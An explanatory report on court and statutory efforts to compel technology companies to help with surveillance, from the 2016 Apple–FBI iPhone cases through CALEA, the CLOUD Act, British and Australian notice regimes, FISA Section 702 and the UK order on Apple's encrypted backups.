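Apple could bypass the passcode on iPhones running older operating systems, and had often done so for investigators. But iOS 8, released in fall 2014, encrypted most of a phone's data by default, with keys derived from the user's passcode and a secret number built into the phone's processor. Apple kept no record of either, and told the Brooklyn court that it could not bypass the passcode on phones running iOS 8 or later. The FBI could not copy the data and crack it on a faster computer, because every guess needed the secret number inside the phone.

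Guessing on the phone itself would have been quick. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possible values, and by Apple's published figure each guess takes about 80 milliseconds:

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

The iPhone's operating system, iOS, imposed increasing delays after wrong passcode guesses, and users could set it to erase the data after ten. Ten guesses at a random four-digit passcode have a one in 1,000 chance of success. On the iPhone 5c, these limits were part of the operating system, so a modified version could leave them out. The FBI could not install such a version itself, because an iPhone runs only system software that carries Apple's digital signature.

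The phone in the California case was an iPhone 5c used by Syed Rizwan Farook, who with his wife had killed 14 people in San Bernardino on 2 December 2015. His employer, San Bernardino County, owned the phone and consented to a search. Early in the investigation, the FBI had the county change the password of the phone's iCloud account. The phone could then no longer back itself up to Apple's servers, where Apple could have retrieved the data. The FBI's director, James Comey, later told Congress that the change was a mistake.

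### What the order required

Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym signed the order on the day prosecutors applied for it, without hearing from Apple. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) told the company to provide "reasonable technical assistance" that would:

- bypass or disable the auto-erase function;
- let the FBI submit passcodes electronically instead of typing them on the screen;
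- make sure that the phone's software added no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware needed.

The order suggested a signed software file that would run in the phone's temporary memory without changing the stored data. Apple would code it to work only on Farook's phone. The company could keep the phone at its own facility and let the FBI guess passcodes remotely. It could also use another method if the government agreed. Apple had to tell the government the reasonable cost of the work, and had five business days to object that the order was too burdensome.

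On 25 February, Apple asked the court to cancel the order. In a passage quoted by emptywheel, it estimated that the work would occupy six to ten employees for a "very substantial portion of their time" over two to four weeks. That is at most 40 weeks of one person's work, which Apple could easily afford. But the company expected more such demands and said it would then need full-time staff in a new "hacking" department, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016).

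### The argument over New York Telephone

The government relied on the Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *New York Telephone*, which concerned devices that record dialed numbers. Courts applying that decision ask how closely the company is connected to the case, how heavy the burden on the company is, and whether the government needs its help.

In its application, the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) said that Apple had the "exclusive technical means" of completing a lawful search. Prosecutors argued that Apple was closely connected to the phone because it licensed the software to users and controlled updates. They pointed out that courts had made phone companies program their equipment to trace calls, and said that the new software would never have to leave Apple's possession. In its *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (2016), the department complained that Apple had designed its products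 so that technology, rather than the law, controlled access to the data.

Apple (2016) answered in a reply brief on 15 March that the phone company in 1977 had owned the lines that criminals were still using, whereas Apple did not own Farook's phone and the crime was over. It added that the phone company also used such recording devices in its own business. In the later tracing cases, the "programming" took less than a minute in one case and was done by a technician at a teletypewriter in another. Apple had never built a system like the one the FBI wanted, and it found the idea of doing so "offensive", a word the Supreme Court had used in weighing the phone company's objections.

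Apple's better argument about burden was about what would happen after it wrote the software. One of its engineers, Erik Neuenschwander, said that adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take only minutes. Comey had told Congress that he would "of course" return to the courts in other cases. The more often Apple used the tool, the more chances a thief would have to steal it. The order's restriction to one phone gave other users little lasting protection, because courts could grant later requests for the same thing.

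### What Congress had and had not decided

Apple also argued that Congress had already settled the matter in CALEA, which exempts information services and does not require even phone carriers to decrypt messages when they lack the key. In 1994 Louis Freeh, then the FBI's director, had assured Senator Patrick Leahy that carriers only had to hand over the data as they had it, and that if it was encrypted, "that is my problem."

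Apple's brief overstated CALEA's design limit when it said that the Act "prohibits" agencies from requiring a specific design. The Act only says that it does not authorize them to do so.

The two sides also disagreed about what Congress's inaction meant. The FBI had drafted a proposal to extend CALEA, with fines and deadlines, and the administration had dropped it. In an August 2015 email to colleagues, the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, Robert Litt, called the legislative climate "very hostile" but wrote that it could change after a terrorist attack in which encryption hindered police. Apple argued that this history proved Congress had refused the power. The government replied that a failed proposal proves little, since legislators may have thought existing law already covered the problem.

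Apple wanted elected officials to decide. In its February motion, Apple accused the FBI of seeking a "dangerous power" that Congress and the American people had withheld (Hackett, 2016, *Apple Says FBI Seeks 'Dangerous Power'*). This was convenient for Apple, which would not have to help the FBI as long as Congress did nothing. But asking legislators to decide also answers much of the complaint that an unelected company was making public policy.

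### Code as compelled speech

Apple argued that writing code is speech, so the order would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment. Federal courts had held that computer code can be protected speech. Writing code involves many choices of language, structure and explanation, and Apple would have had to express a view it rejected about how secure phones should be. It would also have had to sign the code, which it described as endorsing something it considered dangerous.

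Prosecutors doubted that purely functional code deserved this protection. They said they were compelling Apple to remove barriers from one phone, which was conduct and affected speech only incidentally. They also argued that nobody would read the software and that Apple could express whatever it liked in the code as long as it worked. Apple replied that on this theory the government could make an artist paint a poster or an author write a book if the purpose was legitimate.

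Neither court ruled on this argument. The signature seems its strongest part, since it marks the software as approved by Apple. The claim about writing code is harder to limit, because many ordinary regulations make companies change their software, as CALEA does for phone carriers. If every such rule compelled speech, courts would have to apply their strictest constitutional test to much of the regulation of technology. An order to retrain an AI model so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would raise the same question.

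### The Brooklyn ruling

The Brooklyn case began with a much easier request: to unlock an iPhone 5s running iOS 7, which Apple could still do. Federal drug agents seized the phone in June 2014 from Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine trafficker in Queens, but waited more than a year before seeking a warrant to search it. They then asked Apple for help. Apple said it would comply with a lawful order and supplied technical wording for one.

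Magistrate Judge James Orenstein declined to sign the order without hearing from Apple and asked whether the All Writs Act authorized it. Apple then opposed the request and began objecting to similar orders elsewhere. By February 2016, about a dozen such disputes were pending. Feng had pleaded guilty in October, but prosecutors still wanted to search his phone for evidence about his customers and suppliers.

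Orenstein (2016) refused the request on 29 February in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist in the Execution*. Under the All Writs Act, an order must aid the court's jurisdiction, be "necessary or appropriate", and be "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". Orenstein found that the request easily met the first two conditions but failed the third, and gave two alternative reasons.

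For his first argument, Orenstein accepted the government's reading of the Act, under which a court may order anything Congress has not prohibited, expressly or by implication. He thought Congress had prohibited this order by implication. Apple's iMessage and iTunes fit CALEA's definition of information services, which Congress had exempted. Prosecutors objected that CALEA covers data moving across a network, while Feng's data was stored on a phone. Orenstein replied that Congress had regulated stored data in other laws, and that together these statutes formed a comprehensive scheme. Congress had required private companies to help with wiretaps and with devices that record dialed numbers, but had not required this for ordinary search warrants. He concluded that the omission was deliberate, though he called it "a close call".

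Orenstein's second reason, which did not depend on an implied prohibition, was that the Act lets courts fill gaps Congress did not foresee but does not let them give officials a power Congress has considered and declined to grant. He imagined a president proposing a bill to authorize such orders and every member of Congress voting against it. On the government's reading, a court could still issue the orders, because Congress had rejected the power without banning it. Orenstein found this absurd and thought it would hand lawmaking to judges. He also noted that on the day prosecutors filed their request in Brooklyn, Comey told the Senate that the administration was not seeking legislation.

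To show that Congress had considered the issue, Orenstein cited a 1991 bill by Joe Biden, then a senator, that would have required companies to give police readable messages. He also cited the FBI's proposals to amend CALEA and hearings on encryption. But his list included three bills from 2015 that would have forbidden the government to force this kind of help. Congress had not passed those either, so the failed bills are stronger evidence that it knew about the issue than of what it wanted.

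Orenstein added that he would have refused even if the Act had allowed the order. Feng had used his own property, and Apple had declined to help with the search but had not obstructed it. The burden on Apple included a loss of autonomy as well as its costs. When Orenstein asked whether a court could make a drug company supply lethal-injection drugs against its conscience, prosecutors had no clear answer. They also had not proved that they needed Apple's help. In another Brooklyn case a few months earlier, they had told the court that the Department of Homeland Security had technology to bypass an iPhone passcode.

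A commentator at Just Security thought the CALEA argument was stronger than Apple's own version of it in California, but admitted not knowing the statute well enough to judge the argument. The commentator found the second argument much weaker. In an 1867 case, the Supreme Court had read "usages and principles of law" to mean the kinds of court process in use in the states in 1789. On that reading, bills Congress had recently considered would be irrelevant. The history might still have helped Apple in California, where its lawyers argued that no traditional writ had ever made an outsider write software for the police.

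The commentator also pointed out that Orenstein had given several independent reasons for his decision, so the government would have to defeat each one on appeal. But other judges did not have to follow the decision.

### How both cases ended

On 21 March, the day before a scheduled hearing in California, prosecutors told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into Farook's phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked, and Pym canceled her order. The phone contained only information about work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed by poor FBI* (2018).

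In Brooklyn the government appealed on 7 March. On 22 April it told the court that someone had provided the passcode, and three days later Judge Margo Brodie denied the government's request as moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist in the Execution*.

The FBI had not looked very hard for another way into the phone before going to court. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements Concerning its Capabilities* (2018) found that Comey's testimony and the court filings were accurate when made, because the FBI could not yet get into the phone. But the unit handling the phone had not asked the bureau's trusted vendors for help. The chief of another unit, which worked on national security cases, began contacting them only after a meeting on 11 February,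 five days before Pym's order. He knew that one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution, and asked it to finish. The vendor demonstrated its method to FBI leaders on 20 March.

Amy Hess, the senior official who prompted the inquiry, called the phone the "poster child" for the FBI's campaign on encryption. She feared that the first unit's chief had kept quiet about a way into the phone because he wanted a court ruling against Apple. The inspector general found no evidence that anyone had hidden a way in, but the chief admitted he was frustrated that the case could not continue, and he had asked his colleague why he brought in the vendor. The FBI disputed part of this account, saying the vendor had developed its tool independently and without delay.

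These findings support Orenstein's skepticism about necessity. A judge deciding whether the government needs a company's help has to rely largely on what officials say, and in this case the officials had not asked everyone who might know.

### The police case and the count of locked phones

The police had a serious argument, because a judge had approved the search of the phone Farook used and the phone's owner had consented, yet investigators still could not get the evidence. The California State Sheriffs' Association's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2016) stressed that the FBI had lawfully seized a phone used by a mass murderer. Manhattan's district attorney, Cyrus Vance, told Congress about thousands of phones, and a federal officers' association expected requests in cases from homicide to identity theft. These statements supported the claim that the problem was large, but they also supported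 Apple's claim that the case was never about one phone.

The FBI later overstated how many devices it could not open nationwide. Its next director, Christopher Wray, repeatedly put the number at 7,775 for the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 The Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The FBI blamed programming errors that had counted devices more than once across three databases. Even 1,000 locked devices could include important evidence, but the FBI had sought public support using a figure roughly four to eight times the corrected estimate.

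In April 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein released a draft bill, the Compliance with Court Orders Act, which never came to a vote. It would have required a company that received a court order for data to provide the data in an "intelligible" form, or to give the technical help needed to make it so. The draft included a statement that it did not let officials require or prohibit any particular design. But a company that could not decrypt its users' messages could not have obeyed such an order, so the bill would have made end-to-end encryption very risky to sell.

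The failure of this bill strengthened Apple's position under Orenstein's reasoning, because Congress had again considered the power and not granted it. It made no difference under the government's reasoning. Apple would have had a much stronger defense if Congress had passed one of the 2015 bills that would have banned such orders.

### What protected Apple

The security design of Farook's iPhone forced the FBI to ask Apple for help, but it did not give Apple a complete excuse to refuse, because Apple could sign software that removed the limits on passcode guesses, even though it could not read the data itself. The design also did not stop the vendor from getting into the phone.

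The absence of a statute helped Apple in Brooklyn, where Orenstein treated it as a reason to refuse the government's request. It did not stop Pym from signing the California order under the same law before hearing from Apple. Apple's right to object then gave it five weeks, during which the vendor finished the tool that ended the California case. Nobody knows how Pym would have ruled without that tool.

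Public support is harder to credit for the outcome. Industry groups filed briefs for Apple, but polls were divided. In February 2016 the Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of Americans wanted Apple to unlock the phone and 38 percent did not. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, which worded the question differently, found that 46 percent agreed with Apple and 35 percent disagreed. Publicity allowed experts to explain the security risks to the court, but there is no evidence that it made the government withdraw.

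No American appeals court appears to have decided since then whether courts can use the All Writs Act to make a company write software that defeats its own security. In 2018 Reuters reported that a federal judge in Fresno had refused to hold Facebook in contempt for not helping investigators listen to voice calls on its Messenger app. That dispute concerned a wiretap, and the court kept its reasoning sealed. In January 2020 Attorney General William Barr publicly pressed Apple to help unlock two iPhones belonging to the gunman who attacked a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI got into them that May without Apple's help, so the dispute produced no ruling.

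## 2013 to 2024: new laws that compel help, and the limits written into them

In the Apple cases, the two sides argued about what Congress had meant by its silence. Between 2016 and 2024, Britain, Australia and the United States passed laws that each gave officials explicit powers to compel help and set limits on those powers. A limit protects a company most when it rules out a particular demand and a judge can enforce it. Several of these limits only regulate how an official reaches a decision, and one was a promise that Congress never wrote into the law.

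### Microsoft's emails in Ireland

In 2013 federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's account. Microsoft gave them the account information it kept in the United States, but the emails were in a data center in Dublin, and it refused to retrieve them. A trial court held the company in contempt. In July 2016 a federal appeals court reversed, ruling that Congress had not intended warrants under the Stored Communications Act to apply abroad, according to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

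The ruling made access depend on where a company chose to store a message. Microsoft assigned customers to data centers by the country they gave when they signed up, so an American suspect could have shielded emails from a warrant by claiming to live in Ireland.

Microsoft had long asked Congress to update the law. In February 2018 it joined Apple, Google and Facebook in endorsing the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed the next month as part of a spending bill. The Act requires a provider to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it is stored. The government then obtained a new warrant for the same emails, and the Supreme Court ended the case without deciding who was right.

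Microsoft lost the rule it had won in 2016 and could no longer tell European customers that keeping their data in Europe protected it from American warrants. In return it got a clear rule and, as the law firm Shearman & Sterling noted, a way to challenge orders that conflict with foreign law. But a company can use that procedure only if the customer is neither American nor living in the United States, and only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States under the Act. No country had one in 2018, so the procedure would not have helped Microsoft in its own case. Companies can still ask a judge to weigh a conflict with other countries' laws under older legal principles, but the result is less certain.

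The companies also wanted the agreements. American law had generally barred the companies from giving message content to foreign police, who had to ask the US government for help and often waited months. Under an agreement, foreign police investigating a serious crime can send an order directly to an American company, as long as they do not target Americans or people in the United States. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024.

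Under the CLOUD Act, an agreement with a foreign government also "shall not create any obligation that providers be capable of decrypting data", and it may not forbid them to decrypt data. This stops the foreign government from using the agreement to demand a back door, but it does not restrict what that government demands under its own laws. Britain already had a law that allowed such demands when Congress wrote this rule.

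### Britain's technical capability notices

CALEA set the same public requirements for every American phone carrier, whereas Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets a minister write a secret order for a single company. This order, called a *technical capability notice*, makes the company build or keep the means of helping with future warrants. It can require the company to be able to remove encryption that the company applied or had someone apply on its behalf, but officials need separate authority to read any messages.

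The Act sets out these steps:

1. The secretary of state, usually the home secretary, consults the company. The minister must consider the likely benefits, how many people use the service, whether the change is technically feasible, what it would cost and how else it would affect the company.
2. The minister decides that the notice is necessary and that its demands are proportionate to its purpose.
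3. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, reviews both conclusions. The commissioner applies the tests a court would use to review a minister's decision, and must also take account of the Act's privacy duties. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the head commissioner to approve the notice instead.
4. A company that objects can send the notice back to the minister for review. A technical board examines feasibility and cost, and a judicial commissioner examines proportionality. Both must let the company put its case. The minister can then withdraw, change or confirm the notice, but needs the head commissioner's approval to confirm it.

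The company may not reveal that the notice exists unless the minister agrees. If the company refuses to comply, the government can ask a court to order it to do so.

The independent judicial commissioners can stop a notice, but the Act does not prohibit weakening a product's security. A notice can go ahead if the minister and the commissioner think the intelligence is worth the added risk to millions of users. Secrecy makes that judgment harder to get right, because outside experts cannot point out risks that the government and the company have missed. Security researchers pointed out such risks in the San Bernardino case, where Apple's dispute was public.

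A company that asks for a review does not have to carry out the notice until the review ends. Before 2024, it could use that time to redesign its product, for example by turning on end-to-end encryption, so that it had less to give the government by the time the minister decided. The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 bars companies, during a review, from making changes that would reduce their ability to help with warrants. It also lets ministers order companies to tell them about such changes in advance.

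The freeze has a reasonable purpose, since a review would achieve little if the company could make the disputed change before it ended. But it also lets a minister delay a security improvement before anyone has finally decided that the notice is justified. The review was available to companies as a protection against the minister, but a company that requests one must now accept this delay, which it did not have to do before. The public first saw the power used in 2025, when news leaked of a British order to Apple.

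### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Australia's Assistance and Access Act, which Parliament passed on 6 December 2018, goes further than Britain's in one respect that matters to companies. It forbids officials to ask for certain things at all. It created three instruments:

| Instrument | Who issues it | What it can cover | Must the company comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance request | The head of a police or intelligence agency | Help the company can already give, or a new capability | No |
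| Technical assistance notice | The head of a police agency or of ASIO, the domestic security service | Help the company can already give | Yes |
| Technical capability notice | The attorney general, with the communications minister's approval | A new capability | Yes |

When the law passed, a company that defied a compulsory notice risked a fine of about A$10 million. Agencies still need a warrant for anything that required one before the law. A company that helps is immune from civil lawsuits over that help, even if it was answering a voluntary request.

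None of the three instruments may make a company build a *systemic weakness* or *systemic vulnerability*, or stop it from fixing one. The ban expressly covers any new ability to decrypt a form of encryption, and anything that would make encryption or authentication less effective in general. An instrument has no legal effect to the extent that it breaks this rule. On paper, this protects an end-to-end encrypted service more strongly than anything in the British Act.

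Under the Act, a weakness is systemic if it "affects a whole class of technology", but the Act does not define a class. If all smartphones are one class, weakening every phone of a single model might be allowed, but it would not be if each version of an operating system is a class. The definition also excludes a weakness that a company introduces only into devices or services connected with a particular person, provided the weakness does not create a material risk of exposing other people's secure information to someone unauthorized.

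If Australian officials had made the FBI's 2016 request, they would have pointed out that the software was for one dead man's phone. Apple would have repeated the argument it made in California, that someone could steal the software and adapt it to other phones of the same model. The Australian law would have given Apple a rule to rely on and a better chance of winning, but the outcome would still have depended on how a judge or an expert rated the risk of theft.

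Apple and other technology companies objected that the terms were too vague to plan around. The government added the definitions in the last days before the vote, which left little time to test them against real products. Australian companies also feared that foreign customers would stop trusting their software, because a supplier that told customers about a notice without authorization could face up to five years in prison.

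Another objection was that no judge has to approve a notice. A company facing a technical capability notice can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge, who report on whether the notice would break the ban. The attorney general must consider their report but makes the decision. In 2020 James Renwick, the official who reviewed Australia's national security laws, concluded that the powers were necessary, but he wanted clearer definitions and an independent tribunal to approve the compulsory notices. In 2021 a parliamentary committee also supported keeping the powers.

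From December 2018 to June 2020, police reported making 18 voluntary requests and issuing no compulsory notices. These figures exclude the intelligence agencies and any use of the powers since then. They are also not evidence that the ban restrained anyone. Officials may have avoided demands that would break it, or companies may have agreed to requests because they knew a compulsory notice could follow. No court appears to have decided what a systemic weakness is, so the ban's value to a company that wants to refuse a demand is largely untested.

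### A court victory that widened section 702

In the United States, a dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act followed the same sequence as the Microsoft case, but mostly in secret. Section 702 lets officials direct an "electronic communication service provider" to help collect foreigners' messages. One company that received such a directive told the FISA court it was not such a provider. The court agreed in 2022, and the Court of Review upheld the decision in 2023, according to ZwillGen (2023).

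The judges looked at each service separately, so a company could be a provider for one of its products and not for another. Emptywheel pointed out that this company seems to have contested directives for only one type of service and accepted them for another. The published opinions hide the company's name and business, but The Intercept (2024) reported that a senator later revealed it was a data center.

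Congress reversed the result in April 2024. The old definition covered phone carriers, messaging and email services, remote computing services, and other communication providers with access to messages. The new law added any other service provider with access to equipment that is or may be used to carry or store communications. It exempted hotels and similar businesses, homes, community facilities and restaurants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

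Critics thought the clause could reach a commercial landlord or an office cleaner, since both can get at a tenant's computers. The Brennan Center, which campaigned against it, argued that Congress had answered a narrow problem with a deliberately broad fix. The drafters didn't name data centers in the clause because doing so would have revealed to foreign governments which service the court case was about. As a result, other companies cannot rely on the text to limit the clause to data centers.

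Instead, the Justice Department promised, in a letter that Attorney General Merrick Garland (2024) endorsed, to use the new clause "exclusively" for the type of service in the court case. It said that an extremely small number of companies provided this service, and it promised to give Congress a classified list of them and to report every six months on how it used the clause. Senator Ron Wyden answered that the commitment was "worth nothing" because it did not bind even the administration that had made it.

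Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, had pledged to write the limit into law later. In May, after the law had passed, his *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) in the Congressional Record set out the committee's understanding that officials would use the definition only for that type of service. A company could show the statement to a judge, but courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law they have already passed, especially when its words are clear.

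Warner's amendment would have limited the clause to the service described in the court's secret opinion, so outsiders could not have read the full limit. It did not pass; The Intercept reported that Republicans opposed it and that negotiators left it out of the defense bill that December.

It is unclear whether the promise survived the change of administration in 2025. In April 2026, Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, pointed out that the Trump administration had made no such commitment (CyberScoop, *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain*, 2026). However, the Justice Department assured the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, that it was applying the clause only to the services the court had excluded (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

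Both accounts can be true, because describing current practice does not commit anyone to continuing it. The board was also a weaker check than in 2024. President Trump had pushed for its three Democratic members to resign, which left one Republican, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). There is no public evidence that officials have used the clause against landlords or other unexpected businesses, but directives are secret, so any such use would probably not be public.

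### Section 702 expires

Congress had given section 702 an end date of 20 April 2026. Officials cannot avoid an end date by reinterpreting the law, because they have to ask Congress for the power again. This one led to a long fight, but mostly over whether the FBI and other agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications.

House leaders failed to pass a five-year renewal of FISA Section 702 and an 18-month renewal that Trump wanted. Congress instead extended the law to 30 April, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. The House then approved a three-year extension without a warrant requirement, by 235 to 191, according to Nextgov's *House passes 3-year FISA 702 extension* (2026). The bill also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. The Senate declined to take up the bill, and Congress agreed on a further 45 days, The Washington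 Times (2026) reported.

A last attempt to extend Section 702 failed in June with opposition from both parties (Associated Press, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). Democratic support had collapsed after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist who worked on mortgage policy, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Section 702 expired on 12 June.

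The companies' duties did not end when Section 702 expired. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay in force until their own end dates. Companies keep their immunity for obeying a directive and can still challenge one in the FISA court, which can hold them in contempt. The court reached a similar conclusion in Yahoo's case in 2008, after the temporary law behind Yahoo's directive expired, and Congress later clarified the rule. According to the Brennan Center, a company that refused a valid directive would face fines of at least $250,000 a day.

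The FISA court approved another year of surveillance in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, without a new law, officials would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. There were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Officials would need about 960 orders a day to cover that many in a year, and many of the targets would not meet the test because section 702 never required them to be agents of a foreign power.

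In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore section 702, warning that delay would endanger lives. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wanted to move quickly because a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). More than 25 civil society groups opposed using the defense bill this way. Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November, and the law was still expired on 4 December.

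The end date gave critics bargaining power they had lacked in December 2024, when Warner's amendment failed and the wider definition stayed in force. It did much less for companies, because one that received a directive in May 2026 still had the same obligations in July.

### Data centers and AI companies

Congress widened the definition with data centers in mind. A center that houses other companies' servers has access to equipment that stores messages, even if it never handles the messages itself. That equipment includes servers running AI models.

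A company that runs a chatbot was probably already covered. Section 702's definition takes the terms "electronic communication service" and "remote computing service" from the federal criminal code (text reproduced by datenrecht.ch). The second term means computer storage or processing offered to the public. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that AI companies fit at least one of these terms under the Stored Communications Act. Courts have long treated search queries and web forms sent to a company's server as electronic communications, and users send prompts the same way.

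Pfefferkorn also cites a warrant that a federal agent sought under that Act for a ChatGPT user's data, but concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. Pfefferkorn was writing about criminal investigations, and no public ruling applies section 702 to an AI company. But an AI company would struggle to argue that its chatbot meets a definition in one law but not the same definition in the other. The Justice Department's promise would not help the company, because it covers only the clause Congress added in 2024.

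The answer could differ between products, because the FISA court judges each service separately. A developer that sells an agency a copy of its model to run on the agency's own computers probably falls outside the definition for that sale, because it cannot access the messages or the machines.

Section 702 also covers only help with collecting foreign intelligence. Officials could use a directive to get a foreign user's conversations with a chatbot, but not to make a developer accept new uses of a model that the Pentagon has bought. It is less clear whether they could make a developer change its product to save conversations it would otherwise delete. Section 702 requires companies to give the "assistance" needed for the surveillance but doesn't list what that includes.

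A bill that senators introduced in 2026 would repeal the wider definition and have the FISA court supervise demands for technical help. According to a summary by Congress Docket, officials would have to show that the help was necessary, narrowly tailored and not an undue burden on the company or its other customers. The company would not have to comply until the court had approved the specific method. Under current law, the court examines what a particular company has to do only if that company objects or refuses.

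## 2025 to 2026: Apple and the British order on encrypted backups

In February 2025 a leak revealed that Britain had ordered Apple to keep a way of reading its customers' encrypted backups. The order was a technical capability notice. The home secretary can issue such a notice with a judicial commissioner's approval, and the company may not reveal it. Britain reportedly replaced the order that September with a notice covering only British users. Apple's challenge is due for trial in the first half of 2027.

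### What Advanced Data Protection changes

iCloud is Apple's online storage service. By default, Apple encrypts what customers store there but holds many of the keys in its own data centers, so it can decrypt a customer's photos if it receives a warrant. Advanced Data Protection (ADP) is an optional setting that leaves the keys only on the customer's own devices. It covers device backups, files in iCloud Drive, photos, notes and some other data, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Apple still holds the keys for email, contacts and calendars. Customers must first set up a recovery key or a recovery contact, because Apple can no longer help them if they lose access.

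Advanced Data Protection (ADP) adds end-to-end encryption to ten categories of data, and another fifteen have it whether or not the customer turns ADP on (KBY Technologies' *Tribunal Rules Apple Notice Cannot Stay Secret* (2026)).

To answer a warrant for an ADP account, Apple would need a key it never receives. It would have to redesign the feature so that customers' devices sent Apple a copy of the key, or could be made to send one later. In the San Bernardino case, the FBI wanted software for one phone it already had, whereas a redesign of ADP would affect every customer who used it, before the police had named any suspect.

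The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British think tank, argues in its *explainer of the issues posed by the Home Office Technical Capability Notice* that such a redesign moves the weakest point of the system from the cryptography to the company's staff. Criminals can blackmail or threaten employees who can unlock accounts, and any government can send those employees a legal order.

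### The leak and Apple's withdrawal

The Washington Post reported on 7 February 2025 that Apple had received the notice in January. According to the summary in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Singh and Johnson, 2025), the newspaper said Britain wanted a blanket ability to view fully encrypted material, and that no major democracy was known to have made such a demand. The Post's sources included a former White House security adviser. The Times then reported that "Home Office sources" had confirmed the story.

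Apple could not confirm the order. In March, Apple and Google told American legislators that they were not allowed to say whether they had received such orders.

But Apple could stop offering the feature. On 21 February it withdrew ADP from new users in Britain and said that existing British users would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts. Apple had still not set a deadline for this when MacRumors reported on the case in November 2026. Apple says it has "never built a backdoor or master key" for any product and never will.

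Apple did not have to build a new means of access, but the British government still got much of what it wanted. New British customers can use only the default protection, so Apple holds keys it can use to answer a warrant. Martin (2026) writes in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Apple appears to have "effectively complied". A 2024 rule stops companies from making police access harder while they contest a notice, but it would not have prevented Apple from withdrawing Advanced Data Protection (ADP), because removing ADP makes access easier.

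The withdrawal did not satisfy the part of the notice that reportedly covered users in other countries, because they could still turn on ADP. To be released from that part, Apple needed either a court ruling or a change of policy by the British government.

### The government asks for a secret case

Apple took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the judges to keep the existence of the claim and the names of the parties secret, citing its policy of neither confirming nor denying that any particular notice exists. On 5 March it also asked them not to list the hearing publicly, even without the parties' names.

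Singh and Johnson refused to hold the hearing entirely in secret, which they called "a truly extraordinary step". The tribunal announced the date, the case number and the judges' names, and heard the parties in private on 14 March. Ten media organizations, including the BBC, argued in writing for openness, as did five members of the US Congress. On 7 April the judges ruled that the parties' names and the subject of the claim could be made public.

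The judges wrote that the law required them to accept the home secretary's view of the risk to national security unless it was irrational or had some other legal flaw. They rejected that view anyway, but gave their full reasons in a private judgment. They also said they had no power to let Apple discuss the notice with Congress, and that legislators would have to ask the home secretary.

The campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, along with two individuals, filed their own claim the day before the March hearing. They challenge both the lawfulness and the secrecy of the whole system of notices. In July the tribunal refused to let WhatsApp join either case.

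### Pressure from Washington

Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote to two members of Congress on 25 February that forcing a company to create a back door into Americans' data would be a "clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. She said she had not known about the issue before the press reports. After meeting the British prime minister two days later, President Trump told The Spectator that the order was something "you hear about with China".

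American law did not clearly forbid the notice. The CLOUD Act agreement between the two countries bars British officials from using the agreement to target Americans, and The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* pointed out that a demand covering American users seemed to contradict this. But a notice only requires a company to be able to decrypt data, and officials still need a warrant to target anyone. The CLOUD Act's clause on decryption also does not restrict what Britain demands under its own laws. Some American politicians called for Congress to rewrite the Act.

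Political pressure was faster. In a Financial Times report of 20 July 2025, a British official said that the notice annoyed the vice president and that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down" (quoted in a later judgment in the case, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson 2026). On 19 August Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door into Americans' data.

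### The "assumed facts"

The tribunal had meanwhile told Apple and the Home Office to agree on a set of *assumed facts*, which the judges would treat as true in deciding the law. The tribunal could then hear the case in public and decide whether the home secretary may issue such a notice, without establishing that she had issued one or making the government admit it.

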